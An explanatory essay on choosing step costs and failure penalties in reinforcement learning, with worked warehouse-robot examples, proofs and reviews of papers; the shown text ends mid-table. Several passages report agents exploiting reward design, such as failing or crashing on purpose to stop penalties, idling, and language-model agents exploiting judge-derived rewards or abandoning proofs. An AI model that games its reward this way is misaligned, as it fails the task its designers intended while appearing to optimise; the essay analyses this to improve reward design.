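A model that can do grade-school arithmetic doesn't need to run code for it, so a count of 0.02 calls need not mean that tool use has collapsed, though it would look that way on a search task. The call count has to be read alongside accuracy on a task that needs the tool.

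Tool use can also fall without an explicit charge. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that answers questions about images went from about 0.63 tool calls per example to 0.10–0.12 during training, which the paper describes as learned efficiency. When there is a charge, its timing may matter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

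### Penalizing mistakes instead of length

A designer can also penalize a language model for particular bad actions, such as deleting files or phoning someone who has asked not to be called. In *RLVP*, a program with fixed rules checks every action. It subtracts λ when the action breaks a rule and adds β when the action meets a requirement, such as running the tests before submitting a change. Training applies each amount to the tokens of the action that caused it. A separate reward depends on whether the whole task succeeded, and training normalizes the two signals separately so that neither outweighs the other.

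In the runs where a penalty alone reduced success to zero, a model with 30 billion parameters wrote mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. It lost reward for every step the checker rejected and got no reward for a finished proof. In all three runs, the model stopped proving anything. *RLVP* calls this the "inaction trap", but it isn't a learning trap like the wolf's rock, because inaction was the best policy under that reward. The highest possible return was 0, and the model could get it by attempting nothing.

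Adding the recommended credit did not reliably prevent collapse in the proof task. Two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached perfect success. No run that used only credits collapsed.

The full design, which also rewards success and starts from a few demonstrations, did better on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks. On TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system, a penalty for destructive commands reduced rule violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, averaged over five runs. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. It succeeded in 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% without the penalty. The difference is within the noise, and success was too rare for the test to show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

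A penalty can still cause inaction if its rule has little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, a general rule about confirming before each call led the model to stop making the risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a booking before changing it, didn't have this effect, but they did no better than the plain reward for success. In a series of linked file-editing tasks, adding a penalty for each step made learning worse.

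These results need replication. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under the researchers' direction. The paper also reports noisy results, including a 2.4-fold speed-up in an early proof experiment that reversed when the researchers repeated the identical setup. The collapse under a lone penalty is better established because it happened in every run and follows directly from the reward.

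## How large should the penalty be?

A step cost that is too small leaves the agent idle, and one that is too large makes it rush or fail on purpose. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a busy warehouse aisle, where a delivery is worth +1 and a collision −10. It can wait out the time limit of 100 steps, cross cautiously in 20 steps with a 10% risk of collision, cross hastily in 5 steps with a 20% risk, or drive into the nearest vehicle in 1 step. Each policy loses c for every step it lasts:

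| Policy | No charge | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | **0** | **−0.10** | −1.00 | −10.0 | −300 |
| Cross cautiously | −0.1 | −0.12 | **−0.30** | −2.1 | −60.1 |
| Cross hastily | −1.2 | −1.21 | −1.25 | **−1.7** | −16.2 |
| Crash at once | −10 | −10.00 | −10.01 | −10.1 | **−13** |

The best policy changes three times as c rises:

- Caution beats waiting when 80c > 0.1, so above c = 0.00125.
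- Haste beats caution when 15c > 1.1, so above about 0.073.
- Crashing beats haste when 4c > 8.8, so above 2.2.

Crossing cautiously is best over a wide range of penalties, the largest almost 60 times the smallest. A designer who wants cautious crossings therefore only needs a penalty of roughly the right size, such as 0.01.

The penalty must be smaller for a robot that hasn't learned to cross. If it can only wait or crash, waiting returns −100c and crashing returns −10 − c, so it starts crashing at about c = 0.101. Hasty crossing would return −1.7 at that penalty, much better than crashing, but the robot hasn't learned to do it and is in a learning trap. A skilled robot could tolerate a penalty of up to 2.2, more than 20 times as large.

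The range also depends on the robot's skill. If cautious crossings end in a collision 15% of the time, caution is best only when the penalty is between about 0.008 and 0.037. If the risk is 5%, caution beats waiting even with no penalty.

### What a larger charge does to the best policy

Raising a step cost never makes the best policy last longer on average, and never improves its return before the charge. The proof takes a few lines. Let A be a best policy at a charge c₁ ≥ 0, and B a best policy at a larger charge c₂. As before, V is a policy's value before the charge and D its expected duration. Because each policy is best at its own charge,

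V(A) − c₁D(A) ≥ V(B) − c₁D(B)

V(B) − c₂D(B) ≥ V(A) − c₂D(A)

Adding the two lines cancels every V and leaves

(c₂ − c₁) × (D(A) − D(B)) ≥ 0

Since c₂ is larger than c₁, B can't last longer than A. Rearranging the top line then gives

V(A) − V(B) ≥ c₁ × (D(A) − D(B)) ≥ 0

so B's return before the charge can't be higher than A's. With discounting, the same argument holds for discounted durations.

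If the original reward already counts everything the designer cares about, including time, adding a step cost can't improve the best policy. A step cost is justified only if the reward leaves out a real disadvantage of taking longer, or if the agent isn't finding the best policy and the step cost helps it learn.

A larger charge doesn't always cause more collisions. Suppose the warehouse robot could refuse the job, ending the episode after one step with no prize and no penalty. Refusing would return −c and crossing cautiously would return −0.1 − 20c, so the robot would refuse at every positive charge. Its return can fall because it fails more often or because it attempts less, as the language models did when they gave up on hard problems.

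### A charge as a limit on duration

Instead of choosing a charge, a designer might ask for the best policy that lasts no more than a certain number of steps on average. The two approaches are closely related. If A is best at charge c, any policy B that lasts no longer than A satisfies

V(B) ≤ V(A) − c × (D(A) − D(B)) ≤ V(A)

So A is also the best policy under a limit of D(A) steps. The penalty per step is the amount of reward that a policy must gain to justify one more step.

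Finding a charge that matches a chosen limit is harder. Suppose the warehouse wants an average of no more than 50 steps. Below c = 0.00125, the best policy is to wait, which takes 100 steps. Just above it, the best policy is to cross cautiously, which takes 20. At exactly 0.00125 the two are equally good, so the robot can wait in a random 37.5% of episodes and cross cautiously in the rest. It then averages 50 steps and returns −0.0625 before the charge, the best possible under that limit. A designer who adjusts c in small increments to reach an average of 50 would see the robot jump from one behaviour to the other.

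Some compromises between waiting and haste aren't best at any penalty. Suppose cautious crossings end in a collision 19% of the time and so return −1.09 on average before the penalty. Waiting is then best up to a penalty of c = 0.0126, and hasty crossing is best above that, so cautious crossing is never best. A robot that waits in 16% of episodes and crosses hastily in the rest would take about 20 steps on average, the same as a cautious robot, but would return −1.01 before the penalty.

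Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem of this kind called Space Traders. A ship has to take goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a faster direct route where pirates may stop it, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15% of the time. Of the nine possible policies, five can't be improved in both speed and reliability by switching to another:

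| Outward leg | Return leg | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 100% | 22 |
| Direct | Safe | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Safe | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Teleport | 76.5% | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 |

Suppose the trader wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time, which is to go out directly and return by the safe route. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of c per unit of time, this policy beats taking the safe route both ways only if c is above 0.0133. It beats teleporting out and returning by the safe route only if c is below 0.0083, so no value of c makes it the best policy.

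The trader could do better by mixing policies at random. If the ship teleports out on 65% of trips, takes the safe route out on the other 35%, and always returns safely, it succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. That beats the direct-and-safe policy on both measures. Vamplew and colleagues point out that such variable behaviour won't suit every problem.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may act at random, varying the weights on several objectives can find every policy that no other beats on all of them at once. If policies must be deterministic, this method may miss some of them. Randomness helps because, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for discounted problems, the returns achievable by suitable random policies form a convex set, whose boundary has no dents where weighting could miss a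 policy.

Replacing the charge with a direct requirement on success can lead to a needlessly slow policy. Vamplew and colleagues considered an agent that applies the 88% threshold separately on each leg. At the far planet, the agent chooses the direct return because it has a 90% chance of success and is faster than the safe one. Only the safe outward route then keeps the whole trip above 88%. The resulting policy succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, 5.4 more than going out directly and returning safely. The best return route depends on how much risk the rest of the policy takes, and the agent doesn't have that information when it chooses.

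Other ways of combining objectives can find some of the compromises that a weighted sum misses. Chebyshev scoring, for instance, is based on a policy's largest weighted shortfall from a target. It found such compromises in the two experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), but did better than the weighted sum in only one experiment.

### How the charge changes a route

In a well-known teaching example, the best action in each square changes with the step cost. Gao's *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021) uses a grid with three rows and four columns. The robot starts in the top left corner. The bottom right square is an exit worth +1, and the square above it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A robot that hits a wall or the edge stays where it is. Chen's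 slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, list section 17.1 of Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook as the reading for this example.

Without discounting, the best moves according to Gao are:

| Step cost | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | ↓ ← ← ↑ | ↓ wall ← −1 | → → → +1 |
| 0.04 | ↓ ← ← ← | ↓ wall ↓ −1 | → → → +1 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | ↓ → ↓ ← | ↓ wall ↓ −1 | → → → +1 |
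| Above 1.6284 | → → → ↓ | ↓ wall ↓ −1 | → → → +1 |

If each step brings a bonus instead, the robot avoids both exits forever.

At the lowest charges, the robot sometimes pushes against a wall on purpose. From the top right corner it pushes upwards, which never takes it into the −1 exit below, and waits to slip left. This takes ten tries on average. Walking left takes only 1.1 tries but has an 11% chance of ending in the −1 exit. The robot expects a return of about 0.77 from the square to its left, so slipping into the exit loses 1.77. Walking left is therefore better when

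8.9c > 0.11 × 1.77, so c > 0.022

The first row of the table ends here, with the same trade-off between time and risk that made the delivery robot pass closer to the stairs.

The robot's usual route is the same in the second and third rows of the table. It goes down the left side and along the bottom, away from the −1 exit. Its behavior differs only after it slips into the second square of the grid's top row. With a step cost of 0.04 it goes back, while with 0.2 it continues past the −1 exit. A designer who watched only ordinary runs could easily miss this extra risk.

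The listed ranges leave gaps, and an exercise from the University of Waterloo asks students to work out the policies for costs between 0.5 and 1.6. Solving the grid exactly gives four changes at high costs:

- At 0.4526, the robot in the top right corner starts to enter the −1 exit on purpose.
- At 0.7311, it leaves the start by going right, because having the −1 exit nearby has become an advantage.
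- At about 1.564, it heads for that exit from the third square of the top row as well.
- At 1.6497, it also does so from the square beside the exit in the middle row.

These figures differ slightly from the printed ones. The third row of the table applies up to a penalty of 0.4526, and the last row is correct only between about 1.564 and 1.6497, because above 1.6497 the robot no longer goes down from the square beside the −1 exit. Gao doesn't name an edition of the textbook, and other versions of the example may give different boundaries.

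### Setting the charge to one over the time limit

A common rule of thumb is to set c near 1/H, so that an agent that idles for the whole episode loses about as much as it would gain by reaching a goal worth 1. Souza and Velho (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control*, used this rule to train a simulated dog to collect objects. They set the penalty to 0.0005 per step because they wanted a value close to one over the number of steps, so that the total penalty wouldn't overwhelm the other rewards.

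A practical advantage of the rule is that the penalty per second stays the same when the agent acts more often. If the agent acts twice as often, the same period contains twice as many steps, so 1/H halves.

The rule also suits the warehouse robot, whose limit of 100 steps gives c = 0.01, well inside the range for caution. But this depends on the rewards. An attempt that lasts D steps beats waiting under the rule only if

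V − D/H > −1

The charge is therefore too weak when attempts lose nearly as much as the prize is worth, or more. With its limit of twenty steps, the delivery robot that falls down the stairs would attempt a delivery only if its success rate were above about 85%. Below that rate, waiting is still better, however long training continues.

The same rule can be too strong when failure carries a small penalty. Suppose a collision in the warehouse loses only 1 instead of 10, so that caution returns 0.8 before the charge and haste 0.6. The result now depends on the time limit:

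| Time limit | c = 1/H | Cross cautiously | Cross hastily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.01 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| 50 steps | 0.02 | 0.40 | **0.50** |

Shortening the limit to speed up training would double the collision rate, even though both kinds of crossing finish well before either limit.

Setting the step penalty to 1/H, where H is the episode's step limit, gives some protection against agents failing on purpose. Waiting out the episode then loses 1 in total, so an agent that can't reach the goal gains nothing by failing if failure loses at least 1. Souza and Velho's longest episodes had a limit of 5,000 steps, for which the rule gives a penalty of 0.0002 per step. They used 0.0005, so a full episode lost 2.5. Leaving the training area ended the episode and lost only 1. Without discounting, a dog that couldn't find anything would do better to run out of bounds early.

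But the discount factor was 0.995, which limits the total discounted penalty to 0.0005/(1 − 0.995) = 0.1, however long the dog idles. Staying inside the area was much better than leaving, so a designer has to check the discounted total as well as cH.

Souza and Velho provide little evidence about the rule, because they used the same penalty in every experiment and ran each experiment only once. The penalty didn't solve the problem of finding the goal. When only reaching an object earned a reward and the area contained a single object, one trained dog collected 4 objects in testing and left the area 670 times, while another collected none and never left. With 24 objects, a dog trained on the same kind of reward collected 7,119, mainly because an untrained dog met objects by chance more often.

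When a penalty measures a real quantity such as energy use, a short time limit can also make standing still the better choice. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards simulated pedestrians for using little energy. Walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing still. Standing still until the time limit therefore uses less energy than walking to the goal if the limit is less than twice the walking time. An 8-second walk uses less energy than standing still only if the limit exceeds 16 seconds.

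Lengthening the limit would fix this, but the paper rejects that option because longer episodes slow down training. It proposes a timeout penalty instead, which doesn't change how pedestrians trade energy against time on the way.

### What a step is worth when the task repeats

When an agent repeats a job, time spent on one run delays the next. The step cost can then represent an opportunity cost, the reward the agent could have earned in that time.

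If a policy earns V per job and takes D steps, it earns V/D per step in the long run. Write g for the highest rate that any policy achieves. Every policy then has V/D ≤ g, which means

V − gD ≤ 0

The penalty per step, c, should equal g, the highest long-run reward per step that any policy can achieve. If a job earns reward V and takes D steps, the average of V − gD is exactly 0 under the best policy and no higher under any other. An agent that maximises the average of V − cD per job therefore finds the policy with the highest long-run reward per step when c = g.

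For example, suppose a successful job earns 10. A careful policy succeeds 95% of the time in 20 steps, and a quick one 70% of the time in 12:

| What failure loses | Careful policy, per step | Quick policy, per step | Right charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize | 9.5/20 = 0.475 | 7/12 = **0.583** | 0.583 |
| The prize and 10 more | 9/20 = **0.45** | 4/12 = 0.333 | 0.45 |

The quick policy is better if a failure only wastes the attempt, because it soon gets another try, but the careful policy is better if each failure also carries a penalty of 10.

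A designer who doesn't know g in advance can find it by repeatedly setting the charge c to the reward rate of the policy that is best under the current charge. In the first row, with no charge, the careful policy is best because it earns 9.5 per job against the quick policy's 7. The careful policy's rate is 0.475. With c = 0.475, it returns 0 and the quick policy returns 7 − 5.7 = 1.3, so the quick policy is now best. Its rate is 0.583, and no policy does better at that charge, so the search ends.

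A job's duration should include everything that happens before the next job can start. If each failure requires 60 steps of repairs, the careful policy averages 23 steps per job and earns 0.413 per step, while the quick one averages 30 steps and earns 0.233. Repair time can make the careful policy better without a separate penalty for failure. Leaving repairs out of the simulation would make the quick policy look better than it is.

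This argument doesn't justify a charge on the warehouse robot at its current skill level. Every crossing loses reward on average and waiting earns 0, so the best achievable reward rate is 0 and the right charge is also 0. A positive charge needs another justification, such as the value of a customer's time when the reward doesn't include it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes using money as the unit of reward, which would make the costs of delays and collisions easier to compare. Suppose the waiting customer's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent per one-second step, and a collision costs $5. If the reward for a collision is −10, one unit of reward is worth 50 cents and the step cost should be 0.01. If a collision costs $500 and its reward stays at −10, the step cost should fall to 0.0001, and the reward for a delivery should shrink in the same proportion.

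If the agent learns from one endless stream of jobs and maximises its average reward per step, it needs no separate charge for the opportunity cost of a delay, because the delay already postpones the next job. The reward has to include that cost only when training treats each job as a separate episode.

### Deciding when to stop gathering evidence

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the choice between acting now and making another observation, when each observation is penalized and so is acting wrongly. Reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for each question they ask face the same choice.

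Suppose an agent has to identify which of two machines made a batch of parts. One machine makes 60% of its parts red and the rest blue, the other makes 40% red, and both are equally likely. Looking at a part costs c and a wrong answer costs 1. The agent should keep looking until one colour leads by a certain number, and a lower charge makes a larger lead worthwhile:

| Cost per part | Lead needed | Wrong answers | Average parts inspected |
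|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 16.5% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 1.1% | 54 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 0.15% | 80 |
| 0.00001 | 22 | 0.013% | 110 |

This rule is a sequential probability ratio test, which stops once the evidence favours one explanation strongly enough. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. So for a choice between two simple explanations, a constant step penalty leads to the fastest test, on average, for its level of accuracy.

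Chernoff worked out how the result depends on c for small charges, in work now available in a reprint, *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1992). In his later account, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), the chance of a wrong decision is roughly proportional to c, while the average number of observations is about

−log(c)/I

where I measures how much an average observation distinguishes the true explanation from the false one. For the coloured parts, I is about 0.081. Cutting the charge to a tenth therefore reduces errors roughly tenfold but adds only about 28 inspections. In the table, the error rate stays between 11 and 17 times c throughout.

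As a result, doubling a low charge c nearly doubles the errors but saves only eight or nine inspections. A designer who tuned the charge by watching average episode length would barely notice the change.

Most of the remaining loss then comes from inspections rather than mistakes. At c = 0.0001, the agent loses about 0.008 to inspections and only 0.0015 on average to wrong answers. Chernoff warns, however, that these formulas are coarse for samples of moderate size. At c = 0.00001, his formula gives 142 inspections, while the best rule needs 110. He also points out that c has to be measured relative to the penalty for a wrong decision, so halving c has the same effect on when the agent should stop as doubling that penalty.

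The effect of c is different when the agent has to estimate a quantity. Chernoff gives the example of estimating the average of a normal distribution when the loss grows with the square of the error. The expected loss after n observations is kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single observation and k sets how much errors matter. Adding a charge of c per observation and minimising the total gives

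n = σ√(k/c)

Making the charge a hundred times larger reduces the sample to a tenth and makes the expected loss from errors ten times larger. For the coloured parts, the same increase, from c = 0.00001 to c = 0.001, only halves the number of inspections but makes wrong answers about 85 times as common. The effect of a charge therefore depends as much on how quickly extra time reduces mistakes in the task as on the size of the charge.

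These results assume independent observations and known odds. An agent deciding when to cross a road has neither, but its designer can still measure how its error rate changes when it takes longer to decide. *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-rich Regime* (2018) adds that the classical methods leave out the opportunity cost of having other experiments to run. If more batches are waiting, the penalty should include the reward the agent could get by moving on to the next one.

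### Comparing several charges in training

Published experiments that vary only a constant step cost seem to be rare. One appears in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024), which trains agents on rewards derived from a language model's judgements. The agents could exploit these rewards without achieving the goal, so the paper calls a step penalty essential. It compares several constant penalties in a grid world called Lock.

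When the agents received the judgements directly as reward, many of the penalties prevented them from learning the task. The paper's own way of using the judgements was less sensitive to the penalty's size. Each setting was averaged over only three runs, so the results are better evidence that the penalty matters than that any particular value is right.

Directly rewarding an agent for being in a good state leaves a narrow range of suitable penalties. If a square near the goal gives 0.3 per step, the penalty c must exceed 0.3 to make lingering there a net loss. But an agent on a square that gives 0.1 then loses more than 0.2 per step, which may make an early exit attractive if it hasn't yet found the goal.

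An agent's behaviour often changes only when the penalty crosses a threshold, so testing closely spaced values can waste a lot of computing time. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* reports this problem for weights on several objectives, where many settings led to the same solutions as earlier ones. For the warehouse robot, penalties such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would produce three different behaviours, while ten values between 0.01 and 0.05 would all favour caution.

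The designer can also use a sweep to check for learning traps. A policy's average return at charge c is V − cD, so after measuring V and D once, the designer can calculate its return at any other charge without more training. Suppose a robot trained at c = 0.05 always waits, and one trained at c = 0.01 crosses cautiously. At c = 0.05, waiting returns −5 and crossing cautiously returns −1.1. The first robot is therefore in a trap, and raising its charge further may only teach it to crash.

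Episode lengths in a sweep can reveal the same problem. The best episode length never rises with the charge c, so if agents trained at a higher charge reliably take longer than those trained at a lower one, at least one group hasn't found its best policy.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns against choosing a reward just because it makes a particular agent perform better, since this can have unexamined consequences. It recommends using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune a training aid that the designer defines separately. A step cost that represents a customer's time should therefore be based on an estimate of what that time is worth. If the step cost is only meant to get the robot moving, the designer can choose its size by experiment, but should judge the trained robot by its deliveries and collisions, leaving out the step cost.

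## Can the side effects be removed without bringing idleness back?

A step cost makes failure attractive because failure stops the penalties. One correction is to penalize the agent, when an episode ends, for all the steps it avoided. If the designer does this at every ending, failing early no longer reduces the agent's total penalty, but the step cost also gives the agent no added reason to stop idling.

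Suppose c = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and there is no time limit, so an agent that never finishes loses 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 in total. The designer charges 0.01 on every ordinary step and 1 on the last step, in place of that step's 0.01. An episode that ends on step T then loses

c(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ × c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) = 1

for any T. With a time limit H and no discounting, the charge on the last step is c(H − t), where t is the number of steps already charged, and every episode loses cH. For the delivery robot at its 90% success rate, waiting then returns −0.2 and an attempt −0.3. The difference of 0.1 is the same as without any charge, so the robot keeps waiting.

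### Why full compensation changes no ranking

The fully compensated charge is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward on each step. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

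The added rewards cancel when summed. Over three steps they come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The agent can't affect Φ₀, the potential of its starting state, but it can affect where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential therefore has to be 0 wherever an episode ends. Its counterexample has two goals. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

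With Φ = c/(1 − γ) in every state and 0 at endings, the formula gives the compensated charge above. If the designer mistakenly keeps the same potential at endings, the agent loses c on every step, including the last, which is a plain step cost. The leftover term is then γᵀc/(1 − γ), a bonus that shrinks the later the episode ends. A plain step cost affects the ranking of policies only through this bonus, which stops the agent from idling but also makes it hurry and fail early.

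A fully compensated charge can still help an agent that is idle because it hasn't found the reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier proof that adding a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding it to the starting estimates. A compensated charge of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 therefore has the same effect as raising the starting estimates by 1, which leads the agent to explore more untried actions. The charge can free an agent from a learning trap, but attempts still aren't worthwhile if they lose on average.

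Time limits can cause problems when a potential is used to cancel the step cost. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid tasks, the agent lost 1 per step and γ was 0.95. Of the potentials they tested with estimates starting at 0, the best one cancelled the step cost during the episode and added about 20 at the end, even when the 250-step limit cut the episode off. In some of the five runs, the agent learned quickly. In others, it kept returning to squares where the limit had stopped an earlier episode, because it had received the 20 there. Müller and Kudenko expect longer episodes to help. They saw no such problem when a deep Q-network learned the mountain car task, where cancelling the step cost in this way gave the most reliable results.

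The right potential at a cut-off depends on how the agent learns. If the agent bootstraps there, it treats the episode as continuing, so the next state should keep its potential. Setting that potential to 0 would subtract it twice.

### Charging only failures for the steps they save

The designer can instead charge the remaining step costs only when an episode ends in failure. For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the charge is 1 on a failing step and the usual 0.01 on a successful last step. An agent that fails on step 4 loses a discounted total of 1, the same as an agent that waits forever, plus any penalty for the failure itself. An agent that succeeds on step 8 loses only 0.077. Failing is therefore never better than waiting if the agent can wait without other losses, and succeeding still avoids the remaining step costs.

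Behind the locked door, the delivery robot lost 0.7 by falling on purpose and 1 by waiting. Adding the remaining step costs to a fall raises its loss to 1.5, which is the full step charge of 1 plus the 0.5 penalty for falling. The robot then waits, which is the best it can do there. But the same change also makes an agent switch from failing to waiting when it could succeed but hasn't yet learned how.

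The correction slightly weakens the incentive to attempt the task. At its 90% success rate, the delivery robot prefers an attempt to waiting once c is above 0.0093, compared with 0.0081 under the plain charge, because failed attempts no longer reduce its total charge.

How much hurry remains depends on the time limit. For the more practised delivery robot, with a limit of 20 steps, the riskier route past the stairs becomes better at c = 0.059 instead of 0.054. For the warehouse robot, with a limit of 100 steps, a collision now brings a much larger charge, so crossing hastily becomes better than crossing cautiously at c = 0.275 instead of 0.073. The range of charges that favours caution is more than three times as wide.

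Charging only failures for the remaining steps in effect raises the prize for success. Without discounting, it ranks policies the same way as removing every step cost and adding c(H − T) to the prize for succeeding on step T. With discounting and no time limit, the amount added is γc/(1 − γ), so a prize of 1 becomes 1.99 at c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the original prize and failure penalty were accurate, the larger prize makes the agent accept too much risk.

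The final charge also has to cover what the agent would lose by continuing. Hao's robot arm lost 35 by staying 0.3 metres from its goal for 100 steps. If a collision ended the episode on step 5, the arm would lose only about 2. Adding the step cost of 0.05 for each of the 95 remaining steps would raise this loss to 6.7. To remove the advantage of colliding, the charge would also have to include the distance penalty, for a total of 0.35 per remaining step.

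The designer also has to decide which endings count as failures. If the warehouse robot can refuse a job and the designer doesn't count refusal as failure, the robot can avoid the step costs by refusing. Standard test tasks also differ in the reward they give at failure. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), on the step that ends an episode in failure, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah loses 1, the four-legged Go1 receives 0, and Ant still receives its bonus of 1 for being healthy. A step cost that is safe in one of these tasks could encourage deliberate falls in another.

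### Letting the episode continue after a failure

If an episode continues after a failure, the agent can't avoid further penalties by failing. In Hao's version, the arm could still collect its reward after passing through a pillar, so a collision could be a shortcut with little penalty. A more realistic version would leave the robot at the bottom of the stairs, unable to deliver, until time runs out.

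*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses this stricter version. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C on every later step. The paper works out how large C must be for every safe action to be worth more than every unsafe one. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to failure within n steps. The agent might earn r_max on each of those steps before losing C forever, while a safe agent might earn only r_min forever. Safety has the higher return if

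C > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max

If the only reward is a step cost of c, both limits are −c and the condition becomes C > c, so the charge after failure only needs to be slightly higher than the step cost.

If the agent can earn positive rewards on its way to failing, C has to be much larger. With rewards between −0.01 and 0.99 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.12 if failure is at most 10 steps away, and 1.74 if it may be 100 steps away. The equivalent one-time penalties at the moment of failure are about 12 and 174. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also finds that the smallest sufficient penalty can grow exponentially with the time to failure. It adds that when ordinary rewards can be negative, raising γ may increase the penalty needed instead of lowering it. A step cost has this effect because it increases the total cost of waiting, c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.01, that total rises from 1 to 10 when γ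 goes from 0.99 to 0.999.

These conditions apply when the agent can choose an action that is certainly safe. If every attempt carries some risk, waiting may be the only certainly safe action, and a very large C then makes the agent idle again.

### Extra charges at bad endings

Many designers choose a large penalty for failing. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that researchers have paid too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with episodes that can end early. It suggests either a penalty for ending early or a bonus for each step the agent stays alive. The bonus suits a balancing task, where staying upright is the goal. In a delivery task, a bonus large enough to cancel the step cost also removes the agent's reason to stop waiting.

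*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets penalties as multiples of the step cost. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10, the penalty is 1 for passing through a bad region, 10 for passing through the worst kind of region or ending badly, and 100 for the worst ending. The multiplier has to be large enough that saving steps can never make up for a worse outcome. The supporting theory assumes that the result of each action is certain, so it doesn't cover cases where a robot sometimes fails even when it crosses carefully.

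The smallest sufficient penalty can also be estimated from what the agent has learned. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which every step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe ending is one step away. If entering the unsafe ending also carries a penalty of 1, the agent does better by going there, and that penalty has to exceed 2 before the agent prefers the goal. The required penalty is larger when episodes can last longer and when the agent has less control over where it ends up.

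In larger tasks, the method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe ending. If the estimates range from −10 to 1, the penalty is 11. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large slows learning. They report that in simulated control tasks, their agents learned safer behaviour than agents trained with the methods they compared. However, their proof assumes no discounting and treats a policy that never ends as infinitely bad. With discounting or a time limit, the total penalty for waiting is finite, and waiting may be the safest policy available.

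Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020), in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, subtract a constant p at every ending, good or bad, so they don't have to identify failures. They assume that a good ending usually brings a large reward anyway. They argue that this "self-punishment" preserves the ranking of policies because every return falls by p.

That is true without discounting, but their agents used γ = 0.99 and their proof leaves out the discounting of p. At the start of the episode, a penalty of 1 counts for 0.91 if the episode ends on step 10 and 0.37 if it ends on step 100. Discounting therefore makes the penalty equivalent to a survival bonus of p(1 − γ) per step, which is 0.01 for p = 1. Combined with a step cost of 0.01, this bonus almost exactly reproduces full compensation, so the penalty would discourage early failure but would not get idle agents to act.

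Bonyadi and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 on eight Atari games, and a penalty of 1 gave the largest average improvement. They then combined self-punishment with a method that credits earlier actions with later rewards. The combination improved the basic deep Q-network in 26 of 30 games and two newer versions in 19 each, but some scores dropped by up to 50%. These 30-game results don't show how much self-punishment contributed. The agents had no added step cost, so the results provide little evidence about whether self-punishment corrects the side effects of one.

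### Estimating what the unfinished task would have cost

A timeout penalty can depend on how much of the task remains. The pedestrians in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* lose reward for the energy they use. If a pedestrian hasn't arrived when time runs out, the paper charges it for the energy it would have needed to walk the remaining distance d at speed v:

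penalty = (2.23/v + 1.26v) × d

The two numbers are typical values for the energy a person uses, per kilogram of body weight. One version of the penalty assumes the most efficient speed, about 1.33 metres per second. Another uses the pedestrian's own average speed towards the goal during the episode. For a pedestrian 5 metres from the goal, the formula gives:

| Speed used in the estimate | Timeout penalty |
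|---|---|
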